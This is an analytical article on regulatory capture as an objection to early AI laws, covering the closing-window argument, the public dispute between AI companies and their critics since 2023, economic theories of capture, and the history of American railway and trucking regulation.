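# Regulatory capture as a risk of early AI regulation

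## The case for acting early and the capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying older industries such as railways and airlines. Since 2023, the risk of capture has also become a common objection to laws on artificial intelligence (AI), especially laws passed soon, while the technology is changing fast and a handful of companies lead it. Policy writers call these companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose models. They are also the incumbents, meaning the firms already established in the market.

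In entry-barrier capture, an industry obtains or keeps rules that shield established firms from new competitors. In corrosive capture, a term used by the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, an industry weakens, delays or removes rules that it finds burdensome. Opponents of early AI laws mostly warn of entry barriers, while supporters mostly fear corrosive capture and expect it to get worse the longer legislators wait.

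### The closing-window argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually, without machines suddenly seizing control. The paper argues that these systems now serve people fairly well largely because they cannot run without them. Businesses need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, so their rulers have less reason to heed them. The same could happen in other states if AI did most of the work.

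Kulveit and colleagues set no deadline for a response. Their claims do amount to a case for haste, though, once a premise about uncertainty joins them:

1. AI takes over a growing share of the work that people do now, and the companies that build and use it gain economic power.
2. Those companies have reason to spend that power on turning policy and public opinion against safeguards, and each success brings them more of it.
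3. As businesses and governments come to need people less, people lose their means of pushing back.
4. At some point legislatures can no longer enact safeguards over this opposition, and the loss is effectively irreversible.
5. Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies.
6. Governments can still act today.

The conclusion is that governments should enact safeguards soon, before actors strengthened by AI can block them.

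The premise that nobody can see the point coming is from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later and more detailed statement of the case. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day decided to. He lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability and rates how reversible each one is. He rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. By the estimates he cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year, so a limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. He gives the same rating to the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, but rates the political influence of AI companies "reversible".

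That rating matters because the fourth premise is what makes concern about lobbying a reason to act quickly. If voters can later win back what companies have taken, delay means only some years of weaker rules. Barnett does think that company influence aggravates other problems, including society's dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse. So the irreversibility has to come from that dependence or from the technology itself, not from corporate power alone. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that economic, cultural and political losses reinforce one another until the usual ways of correcting course stop working.

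The argument for acting early also assumes that a safeguard, once enacted, will survive the pressure that would have blocked it later. Kulveit and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value lost by following it.

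*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, questions their shared assumption that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. That assumption has held so far. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

One reason not to wait for better evidence, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), is that the companies regulation would affect also do much of the research regulators would rely on. Evidence will accumulate with time, but these companies may produce much of it. The paper compares the situation with tobacco and fossil fuels, where firms denied risks and so delayed rules until long after they were necessary.

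### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this combination of an information problem and a power problem the Collingridge dilemma.

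The closing-window argument is about the power problem. The capture objection draws on the information problem and also extends the power problem to the law itself, because a statute can become as entrenched as a technology. Winter and Bullock (2026) remark in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes tend to be "much stickier and more path-dependent" than one might expect. Both sides rely on this stickiness, since it would allow an early safeguard to outlast the pressure against it but would also preserve an early mistake.

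Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They want this spending to start now because recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing takes years, and a government that begins only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately. In *The closing window for AI governance*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, call the window "rapidly narrowing" but also warn that the European Union's AI Act may be premature and may commit institutions to a path that AI does not follow. The Act took more than three years to pass, and they expect it to be difficult to amend.

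Acting early can mean different things. Barnett mostly recommends groundwork: tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor them, and making developers report capabilities and incidents. A government could do much of this without deciding how anyone must build a model. But he would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers towards renting from large data centres. Whatever their safety merits, these two measures would favour existing chip makers and the largest cloud companies, which is the sort of effect that critics of early rules worry about.

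### Three claims against haste

People who raise the capture objection often combine several complaints. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law review article, claims within a few pages that premature regulation may entrench incumbents, that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that early designs may become locked in. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence to be a reason to wait.

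**Early rules create moats.** Regulation can create a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, if compliance costs a newcomer proportionally more than an incumbent or if only incumbents can realistically obtain a permit. This counts against a law only if the burden falls on firms that could otherwise have competed. A reporting duty, for example, does not exclude a company that could never have paid for the computing power to train a frontier model. It counts against acting early only if the harm also comes from the timing. If the same law would protect incumbents just as well in 2030, the problem is the law itself, and delay would not fix it. Timing does matter if the market is still open today, because a barrier now would determine which firms occupy it for years. It matters much less if a few firms are already far ahead.

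One form of the capture objection is that incumbents write early rules. For this to count against acting early, the resulting rules have to be worse for the public than the realistic alternative, which may be no rules at all, and the companies' influence has to be greater now than it will be later. Showing that companies took part in the drafting is not enough, since they may know things that legislators need to know. The closing-window argument assumes instead that the companies' power is growing. If that is right, a legislature that cannot resist them this year will be in a weaker position in five years, and the objection becomes a reason to act sooner.

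One reply to the case for acting early is that while a technology is new, its makers may be almost the only people who understand it, so officials have to rely on their expertise. With time, officials and independent researchers catch up. The disagreement therefore depends on whether public expertise grows faster than corporate power, and a government can add to its expertise by hiring. What the companies want also matters. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others, and only the last of these requires a new rule.

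**Early rules freeze immature designs.** Of the three complaints, this one is the most closely tied to timing, because lawmakers know least at the start. Dickinson writes of regulators "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". He adds that American agencies often avoid updating their rules because procedure has made rulemaking slow and legally risky. But the complaint holds only if the rule prescribes a particular technical method (a design standard) instead of prescribing a result and leaving the method open (a performance standard), the method goes out of date, and legislators or regulators fail to replace it. For example, a duty to publish a safety policy fixes much less in place than a duty to run a named test.

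Regulation can also lock in existing designs and shield large firms from competition without any capture. A legislature can overrule the whole industry, misjudge the technology, and end up with an outdated rule that only large firms can afford to follow. Excluding lobbyists from the process would not prevent that outcome.

Dickinson would instead rely on general law, such as liability for harm, contract and consumer protection, and let judges adapt it case by case. He would keep new statutes on technology rare at any date, so his argument is not really about timing. Courts mostly provide remedies after harm has occurred, which is little help against the irreversible losses described by Barnett and by Kulveit and colleagues.

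### The public dispute since 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman told the senators that his first step would be to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). The agency might be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Altman also said that he did not want to run it. His proposal would require companies like OpenAI, and anyone trying to catch up with them, to get permission for their work.

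Three weeks later, on 6 June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay in defence of AI, which Guzman (2023) described as a manifesto. Andreessen divided the supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "Bootleggers", who stand to make money from the rules. The labels recall Prohibition in the United States, which suited both preachers and illegal liquor sellers. He wrote that the Bootleggers tend to win, and that they get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). In this version of the objection, the Baptists' sincerity makes no difference, because incumbents still benefit from the public pressure they create.

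The dispute became personal in October 2025, just after California enacted SB 53, which requires transparency from large AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly backed the law. On 14 October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, replied to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

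Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his reply to the moat claim, which was that simple rules with thresholds that exempt start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had supported a state law because Congress had not acted. He also argued for acting early because modest rules now might avert the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that, in his view, nuclear power had suffered. On that reasoning, the danger of delay is that a later law will be too harsh, whereas the closing-window argument is that it will be too weak or will never pass.

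A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long statement disputing what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Amodei took care to agree with Vice President JD Vance on maximising helpful uses of AI and minimising harmful ones. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, defended the company. Elon Musk, who ran the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to use their influence in California to make law for the whole country. So many of the participants had a financial interest in the dispute that their motives are a poor guide to who was right. The rules themselves are a better guide, and they had changed a good deal. Altman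 had proposed a licence in 2023, whereas SB 53 was a disclosure law with size thresholds, yet Sacks's charge was close to Andreessen's.

By September 2026 OpenAI had adopted the closing-window argument. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that policymakers had "a closing window to establish durable safeguards". He asked Congress for mandatory rules that would cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and said that the rules should not entrench incumbents. He counted SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI had supported, although after the bill passed in 2025 the company had said only that it could "live with it". Lehane argued that the window is closing because capabilities are outpacing the institutions that govern them. He did not mention the possibility that companies such as OpenAI will grow strong enough to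 block safeguards, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

Critics on the right and the left answered within two weeks. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, likened the AI companies to the airlines that had captured their regulator. A column of the same title in The Patriot Post (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in the way of safety. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because big business had created the rules in the first place. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, had warned that the company's approach to regulation could produce an oligopoly. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed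 no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. In October, Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, attacked a federal bill that Anthropic had been offering to lawmakers.

The emphasis had thus moved from who the rules would shut out of the market to who was drafting them. Critics such as Sacks and Andreessen saw capture as a reason to have fewer AI laws, whereas Noah wanted regulation that the companies had not designed. Someone can hold Noah's view and still want regulation soon.

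As of December 2026, the rules in force include the EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In 2026 California's legislature also passed SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864. Proposals include frontier safety legislation in Massachusetts and, at the federal level, Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI.

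## How an industry gains influence over its regulator

### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Most economic explanations of capture start from the work of George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists of his time assumed instead that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but later writers have identified it with the idea.

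Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy and political parties sell. The industry offers votes and resources such as campaign money and jobs for party workers. In return, the state can give it subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices and was worth about $2.5 billion to the industry. The cost was about $25 a year for each of the roughly 200 million people then in the United States. Suppose 50 refiners shared the gain equally, at $50 million each. A refiner that spends $1 million on lobbying, and so raises the chance of keeping the quota by ten percentage points, can expect to gain $5 million. A citizen whose letter to Congress raises the chance of abolition by one in a million can expect to gain a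 four-hundredth of a cent. The refiner therefore has good reason to lobby, while the citizen has little reason even to find out that the quota exists. As a result, the quota survives even though the public loses twice what the industry gains.

The refiners also have trouble organising, because a firm that contributes nothing to the lobbying still benefits from the quota. A small group overcomes this problem more easily than a large one, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Frontier developers are well placed to organise because there are only a handful of them. But their customers can also lobby effectively when they are organised. Stigler found that states with many livestock farmers, who hire veterinarians, were slower to require veterinarians to hold licences. Many buyers of AI are large companies with lobbyists, and they have reason to resist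 a rule that would raise its price.

Stigler argued that refiners preferred an oil import quota to government payments because payments would attract new refiners, who would claim a share of the money. From this he hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The quota is a clear example of entry-barrier capture. But regulation that keeps newcomers out can still favour small established firms over large ones. In Stigler's data, the quota let the smallest refiners import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms also have votes and representatives.

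The statistical evidence in the article is weak. Stigler showed that in the early 1930s, states tended to allow heavier lorries where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with lorries. But when he tried to predict when states would license eleven occupations, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

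### Why regulators divide the gains

A captured regulator seldom gives the industry everything it wants, although Stigler's account implies that it would. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) explains why. Stigler had treated regulators as passive, but Peltzman assumed that they think about their own political futures (Chicago Booth, *Unintended Consequences*). A regulator who favours producers too heavily provokes opposition from consumers, and quieting that opposition is costly.

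In Peltzman's model, a regulator loses political support when consumers pay a higher price and gains it when the industry earns a higher profit. The regulator raises the price until the support lost from one more increase equals the support gained from the extra profit.

A made-up market shows where that point lies. Suppose a product costs $20 a unit to make, and buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The industry earns most at a price of $60, when it sells 40 units for a profit of $1,600. Cutting the price to $50 costs the industry only $100 but leaves buyers $450 better off, so the regulator can please buyers with little loss to the industry. Near the competitive price of $20, the industry gains almost as much from a price rise as buyers lose. Raising the price from $20 to $30 gives the industry $700 and costs buyers $750. A regulator who values a dollar of profit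 twice as much as a dollar of benefit to buyers would choose a price of about $47, well above the competitive level but below what the industry would choose.

A rule can therefore burden an industry and still be partly captured. This also makes capture harder to recognise from the outside. An AI law that places light duties on the largest developers and exempts small ones could be a political bargain of the kind Peltzman described, or a sensible attempt to regulate only where the danger is.

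Peltzman later restated Stigler's thesis in less absolute terms. He accepted that some regulation improves health or safety on balance, but noted that it may still favour large firms, which can bear the cost of drug trials or banking rules more easily than small ones (summarised in Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

### Dependence on the industry's information

A regulator can also lose its independence because the industry knows more than it does. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in 1991 with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature does not know the firm's costs, but the agency investigates and sometimes finds evidence that the firm could produce more cheaply than it admits. If the agency reports this, the legislature pays the firm less. The firm will therefore offer the agency up to the value of that lost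 income, perhaps as a favour or a later job, to keep quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by making the rules less generous so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence.

The model concerns costs, but the same reasoning applies to safety. A developer learns what its AI system can do before anyone else, and an agency that finds something alarming could prompt a stricter rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that mathematical work of this sort, including a later book by Laffont and Tirole, does not test the theory empirically and has little bearing on the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

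Companies can exploit their information advantage without offering anyone anything. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have statistics that officials lack.

Companies can also overwhelm a regulator by submitting more information than officials can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It counted the sources cited in each comment, adjusting for the comment's length. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited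 between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited about eight times as much research. The paper found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

This is useful evidence against the view that companies overwhelm agencies with technical papers. It is weaker evidence against capture through information more broadly, because a citation count doesn't show what a company withheld, which is central to Laffont and Tirole's model. The count also doesn't measure influence. Companies also have lobbyists and private meetings. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited laws and government documents far more often than the companies did.

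### Jobs, shared culture and status

Officials often leave an agency to work in the industry it regulates, and people from the industry often join the agency. This "revolving door" can influence decisions because an official who hopes for an industry job may avoid offending a future employer, and a former official brings the company contacts and knowledge of how decisions are made. One interviewee in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* expected whoever wrote the first AI rules to be "highly sought after" for this reason. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

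The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door has mattered in AI policy so far, and some thought it was not yet a major problem. The revolving door also has a benefit, since a government that refused to hire from the industry would struggle to recruit people who understand the technology.

An industry can influence its regulator without any exchange. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators come to think like the people they regulate. This may happen because regulators see themselves as part of the same group, move in the same social circles, or defer to people of higher status. Regulators influenced this way may be sincere and unaware of the influence.

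Experts raised status as a concern in seven of the 17 AI interviews. One expert described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said company executives dismissed outside experts as out of date. Nobody suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry, as Kwak believes happened in finance. Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to entry. A whole industry can unite behind the message that regulation is excessive, whereas a barrier helps some firms and harms others.

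### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory does not explain how politicians can openly defend a rule that mainly benefits a few firms. Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in 1983, using the example of a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the law because they object to Sunday drinking, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists give the law a respectable public justification, while the bootleggers quietly supply money. The two groups need not cooperate, or even know of each other.

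Bootleggers and Baptists do not want quite the same thing. Bootleggers want the law to stop legal sales but not drinking, so a law that actually kept people sober on Sundays would ruin them. The details of a rule therefore matter as well as who supports it. If campaigners and large companies both support a safety measure, it helps to check whether the companies also support the parts that would cost them money.

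Andreessen used Yandle's labels in 2023 to argue that incumbents would profit from public fear of AI. But the Baptists can be right about a law even if bootleggers profit from it. The Sunday law may reduce drunkenness enough to justify the extra income it brings bootleggers. The theory explains how such a coalition gets a law passed, but not whether the law is good.

### Opposite remedies for the two kinds of capture

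Mid-twentieth-century writers who warned of capture mostly meant entry barriers. Carpenter and Moss argue that the most alarming recent cases in the United States have been corrosive, meaning that they weakened regulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Some banks also chose their legal form to come under the most lenient regulator.

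The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies. Repealing or loosening a licensing rule helps the public if the rule exists mainly to exclude competitors. But if an industry has weakened a safety rule, repeal removes whatever protection is left, and the public needs a stronger rule or a regulator that will enforce it. Someone who argues against having any AI law because a weak one has been captured is applying the remedy for entry barriers to a case of corrosion.

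A single provision can also involve both kinds. An interviewee in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* said the industry could weaken regulation by moving duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. That would lighten the rules for developers while raising costs for other firms, some of which might compete with the developers.

The severity of capture matters as much as its kind. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better served by abolishing or completely replacing it. Suppose a well-written safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public, after costs. If industry influence reduces that to $60 million, the capture is weak, and repeal would lose the public $60 million a year. If industry influence makes the rule do $20 million of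 net harm a year, the capture is strong. Stigler's followers tended to assume the strong kind. The case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book, most of them American, found that industry influence was real but limited. The prospect of companies influencing an early AI law is therefore a reason to have no law only if their influence would destroy most of the law's value or make a better one harder to pass later.

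### How to test a claim of capture

People apply the word loosely. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea "much-abused" and asks for more rigour. Carpenter and Moss propose that anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, so that critics could show it to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
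3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Even the American airline regulator, which Carpenter and Moss regard as probably the closest match, does not meet this standard, because there is too little proof that the airlines caused the policy. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error.

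Stigler had recommended nearly the reverse procedure, inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A benefit to an industry may be a mistake, a coincidence or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

A firm's support for a rule does not prove that the regulator has been captured. Carpenter and Moss discuss American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule could also have lasted because the public supported it or because American institutions make any rule difficult to change.

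A company may support a rule for reasons other than hoping it will keep competitors out. It may believe in the rule, want predictable law, or expect something worse if it refuses. The former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. That motive comes closest to Stigler's theory. The paper also reports that many companies endorse AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, which makes their endorsements a poor guide to what they want.

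Under this test, Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency was at most an attempt at capture. Critics could reasonably point out that OpenAI stood to gain from it, but Congress did not create the agency, so policy did not shift. The test is harder to apply to corrosive capture of the kind expected under the closing-window argument. If lobbying stops a bill, there is no captured rule to examine, so a critic has to show that the bill would have passed and would have served the public. Carpenter and Moss are also more reluctant to call it capture when elected legislators, rather than an agency, weaken a rule, because voters can hold legislators to account.

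The test is designed for judging existing rules. A legislator deciding whether to act early needs to know how likely capture is and what kind to expect, but the evidence on this from AI policy is still limited.

### Two studies of influence over AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, research organisations, advocacy groups and think tanks, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others, and arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Advocacy,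 such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and selective release of information in nine.

The experts mainly feared absent, weak or lopsided rules. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not trying to keep competitors out because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is weaker now that AI companies have large businesses to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers mattered little when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That reason is still relevant to frontier developers, but not to firms that build smaller models.

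Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They record what informed people believed early in 2024 and do not measure how often the companies succeeded.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these in 100 articles. Members of the team had collected 25 in a discussion group, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, between late 2023 and early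 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and public debate, and evasion of the law, which covers ignoring privacy, copyright, labour and antitrust law or interpreting it in disputed ways.

How the researchers chose the articles affected what they found. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles they gathered themselves but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled these differences by discussion and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

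A larger problem is that the list of what counts as an instance includes sponsoring conferences, exaggerating what a technology can do and breaking existing laws. These may be objectionable, and some may help a company influence regulators, but few would satisfy Carpenter and Moss's test without evidence that a policy changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure the extent of capture or establish any causal link with regulatory outcomes. Their total of 249 therefore describes how often certain kinds of conduct appeared in the news.

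The arguments recorded alongside this conduct are better evidence of the direction of the pressure. The most common, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came next, in 15. Other arguments appealed to national interest or competitiveness, or held that rules should wait until the technology had matured. Nearly all favored fewer, later or looser rules, as one would expect of corrosive capture. However, companies that wanted regulation as a barrier to entry would probably not say so in public, so news reports are a poor source of evidence for that motive.

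## Railways, trucking and airlines: agencies that restricted competition

Economists know more about the effects of regulating American transport than about the effects of any AI policy so far. Two federal agencies controlled prices and entry for decades, and Congress later removed most of those controls, so researchers can compare firms before and after the change, or regulated firms with unregulated ones. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) regulated railways from 1887 and trucking from 1935, and closed in 1995. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated airlines from 1938 to 1984. Both are standard examples of entry-barrier capture. There is strong evidence that both agencies kept competitors out, but less evidence that the industries caused them to do so.

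### Who wanted the Act of 1887

In the 1880s, several American railways competed for traffic between large terminals such as Chicago and the Atlantic ports. They formed cartels to hold rates up, but the cartels kept breaking down. Many smaller places had only one railway, which could charge close to a monopoly price. A shipper in a small town might therefore pay more than a shipper in Chicago for a shorter trip on the same line.

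Congress considered more than 150 bills to regulate railways over nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The states regulated railways until October 1886, when the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the Wabash railway that they could not regulate traffic between states. President Grover Cleveland signed the federal Act in February 1887. It required "reasonable and just" charges and created the ICC, which could strike down an unjust rate but could not set a new one. The Act also banned pooling, in which competing railways shared traffic or revenue, and barred a railway from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it.

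The historian Gabriel Kolko's 1965 book, reissued as *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916* (2015), called the railways "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" in those years. Until then, historians had usually held that farmers and other shippers won the Act over the railways' resistance. Kolko argued that the railways wanted the stable rates and profits their cartels had failed to secure, and that they preferred a federal regulator to state commissions, which they found punitive and harder to influence.

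Kolko conceded that the railways had not, strictly speaking, started the movement, and that no law could have passed without shippers' support. But he thought shippers were so divided that the railways could always recruit some of them. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, a reply to Kolko's book, Harbeson (1967) questioned how much the railways had gained from later laws. The Elkins Act of 1903, for example, raised railway earnings by suppressing secret discounts to favoured shippers, but Harbeson saw no proof that published rates had risen significantly or that earnings had become unreasonable.

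The ban on pooling is also a problem for Kolko's argument, because legal pools would have been the most direct way to rescue failing cartels. The railways opposed both the ban and the short-haul rule, but they did get a commission, which they preferred to enforcement by the courts.

The short-haul rule may still have helped the railways. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, modelled its effect on a railway that had a monopoly in one market and competitors in another. In a made-up example, every load costs $4 to carry. A railway carries 100 loads at $10 each from a town that only it serves, and 200 loads from Chicago, where competition holds the rate to $5. Its profit is $600 from the town and $200 from Chicago. The rule then forces it to charge both the same rate, and it settles on $7. The town and Chicago now send 150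 loads each. Profit from the town falls to $450, but profit from Chicago rises to $450, so the railway's total profit rises from $800 to $900.

The railway could not have raised its Chicago rate alone, because its rivals would have taken the traffic. The rule raises its rivals' rates at the same time. The railway and the town's shippers gain, and shippers in Chicago pay for it.

The railway would lose with other numbers, so Gilligan and colleagues looked at share prices from 1884 to 1888. They followed five groups of railways and one group of coal companies, which sent much of their freight over short distances. They measured unusual gains around the Wabash ruling, which made a federal law more likely, and around the ICC's first strict readings of the short-haul rule in spring 1887. Across the two events, coal shares gained about 16 per cent and railway shares about 6 per cent on average.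 The railways with the least stable cartels did not gain the most, as they should have if the Act had worked by supporting cartels.

These estimates come from two short periods, and several of the gains for individual groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Later share-price research found that the ICC's early rulings on the short-haul rule reversed part of the railways' gains, which casts doubt on whether the rule produced them. That research still supported the broader conclusion that several interests had shaped the Act. *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), by the same three economists, defended that conclusion, arguing that the Act had to satisfy both a House and a Senate in which shippers and railways had different strengths.

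Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, doubted that railway economics explained the votes at all. In July 1886 the House chose the tougher of two bills to regulate railways by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for the tougher bill, which would have lost without them. A member's general position on big business, estimated from votes on all subjects, predicted his vote on railways better than his district's railway interests did. On either account, the railways influenced the Act of 1887 but did not dictate it.

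### From maximum rates to minimum rates

The ICC was weak at first. The Supreme Court greatly weakened the short-haul rule in the 1890s, and the ICC gained effective control over rates only with the Hepburn Act of 1906. Until some years after that Act, the main aim of regulation was to stop railways from charging too much.

Congress changed that aim in 1920, when it returned the railways to private operation after the First World War. As *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act 41 Stat. 456 (1920)* explains, the new law was meant less to prevent abuses than to strengthen the industry. It required the ICC to set rates that would give the railways a fair return on the value of their property, and allowed it to set minimum rates. A minimum rate protects carriers from competitors willing to charge less, unlike a maximum rate, which protects customers from a monopoly. But a minimum rate is of little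 use to railways if customers can switch to carriers that the regulator does not control, as they could by the 1920s with trucks.

In *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation*, Moore describes pressure and lawsuits from railways as the chief forces behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. Truckers opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s. They then experienced it under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression measure that let industries write codes of conduct restricting competition. When the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, the American Trucking Associations began to support federal regulation, and Congress put trucking under the ICC the same year.

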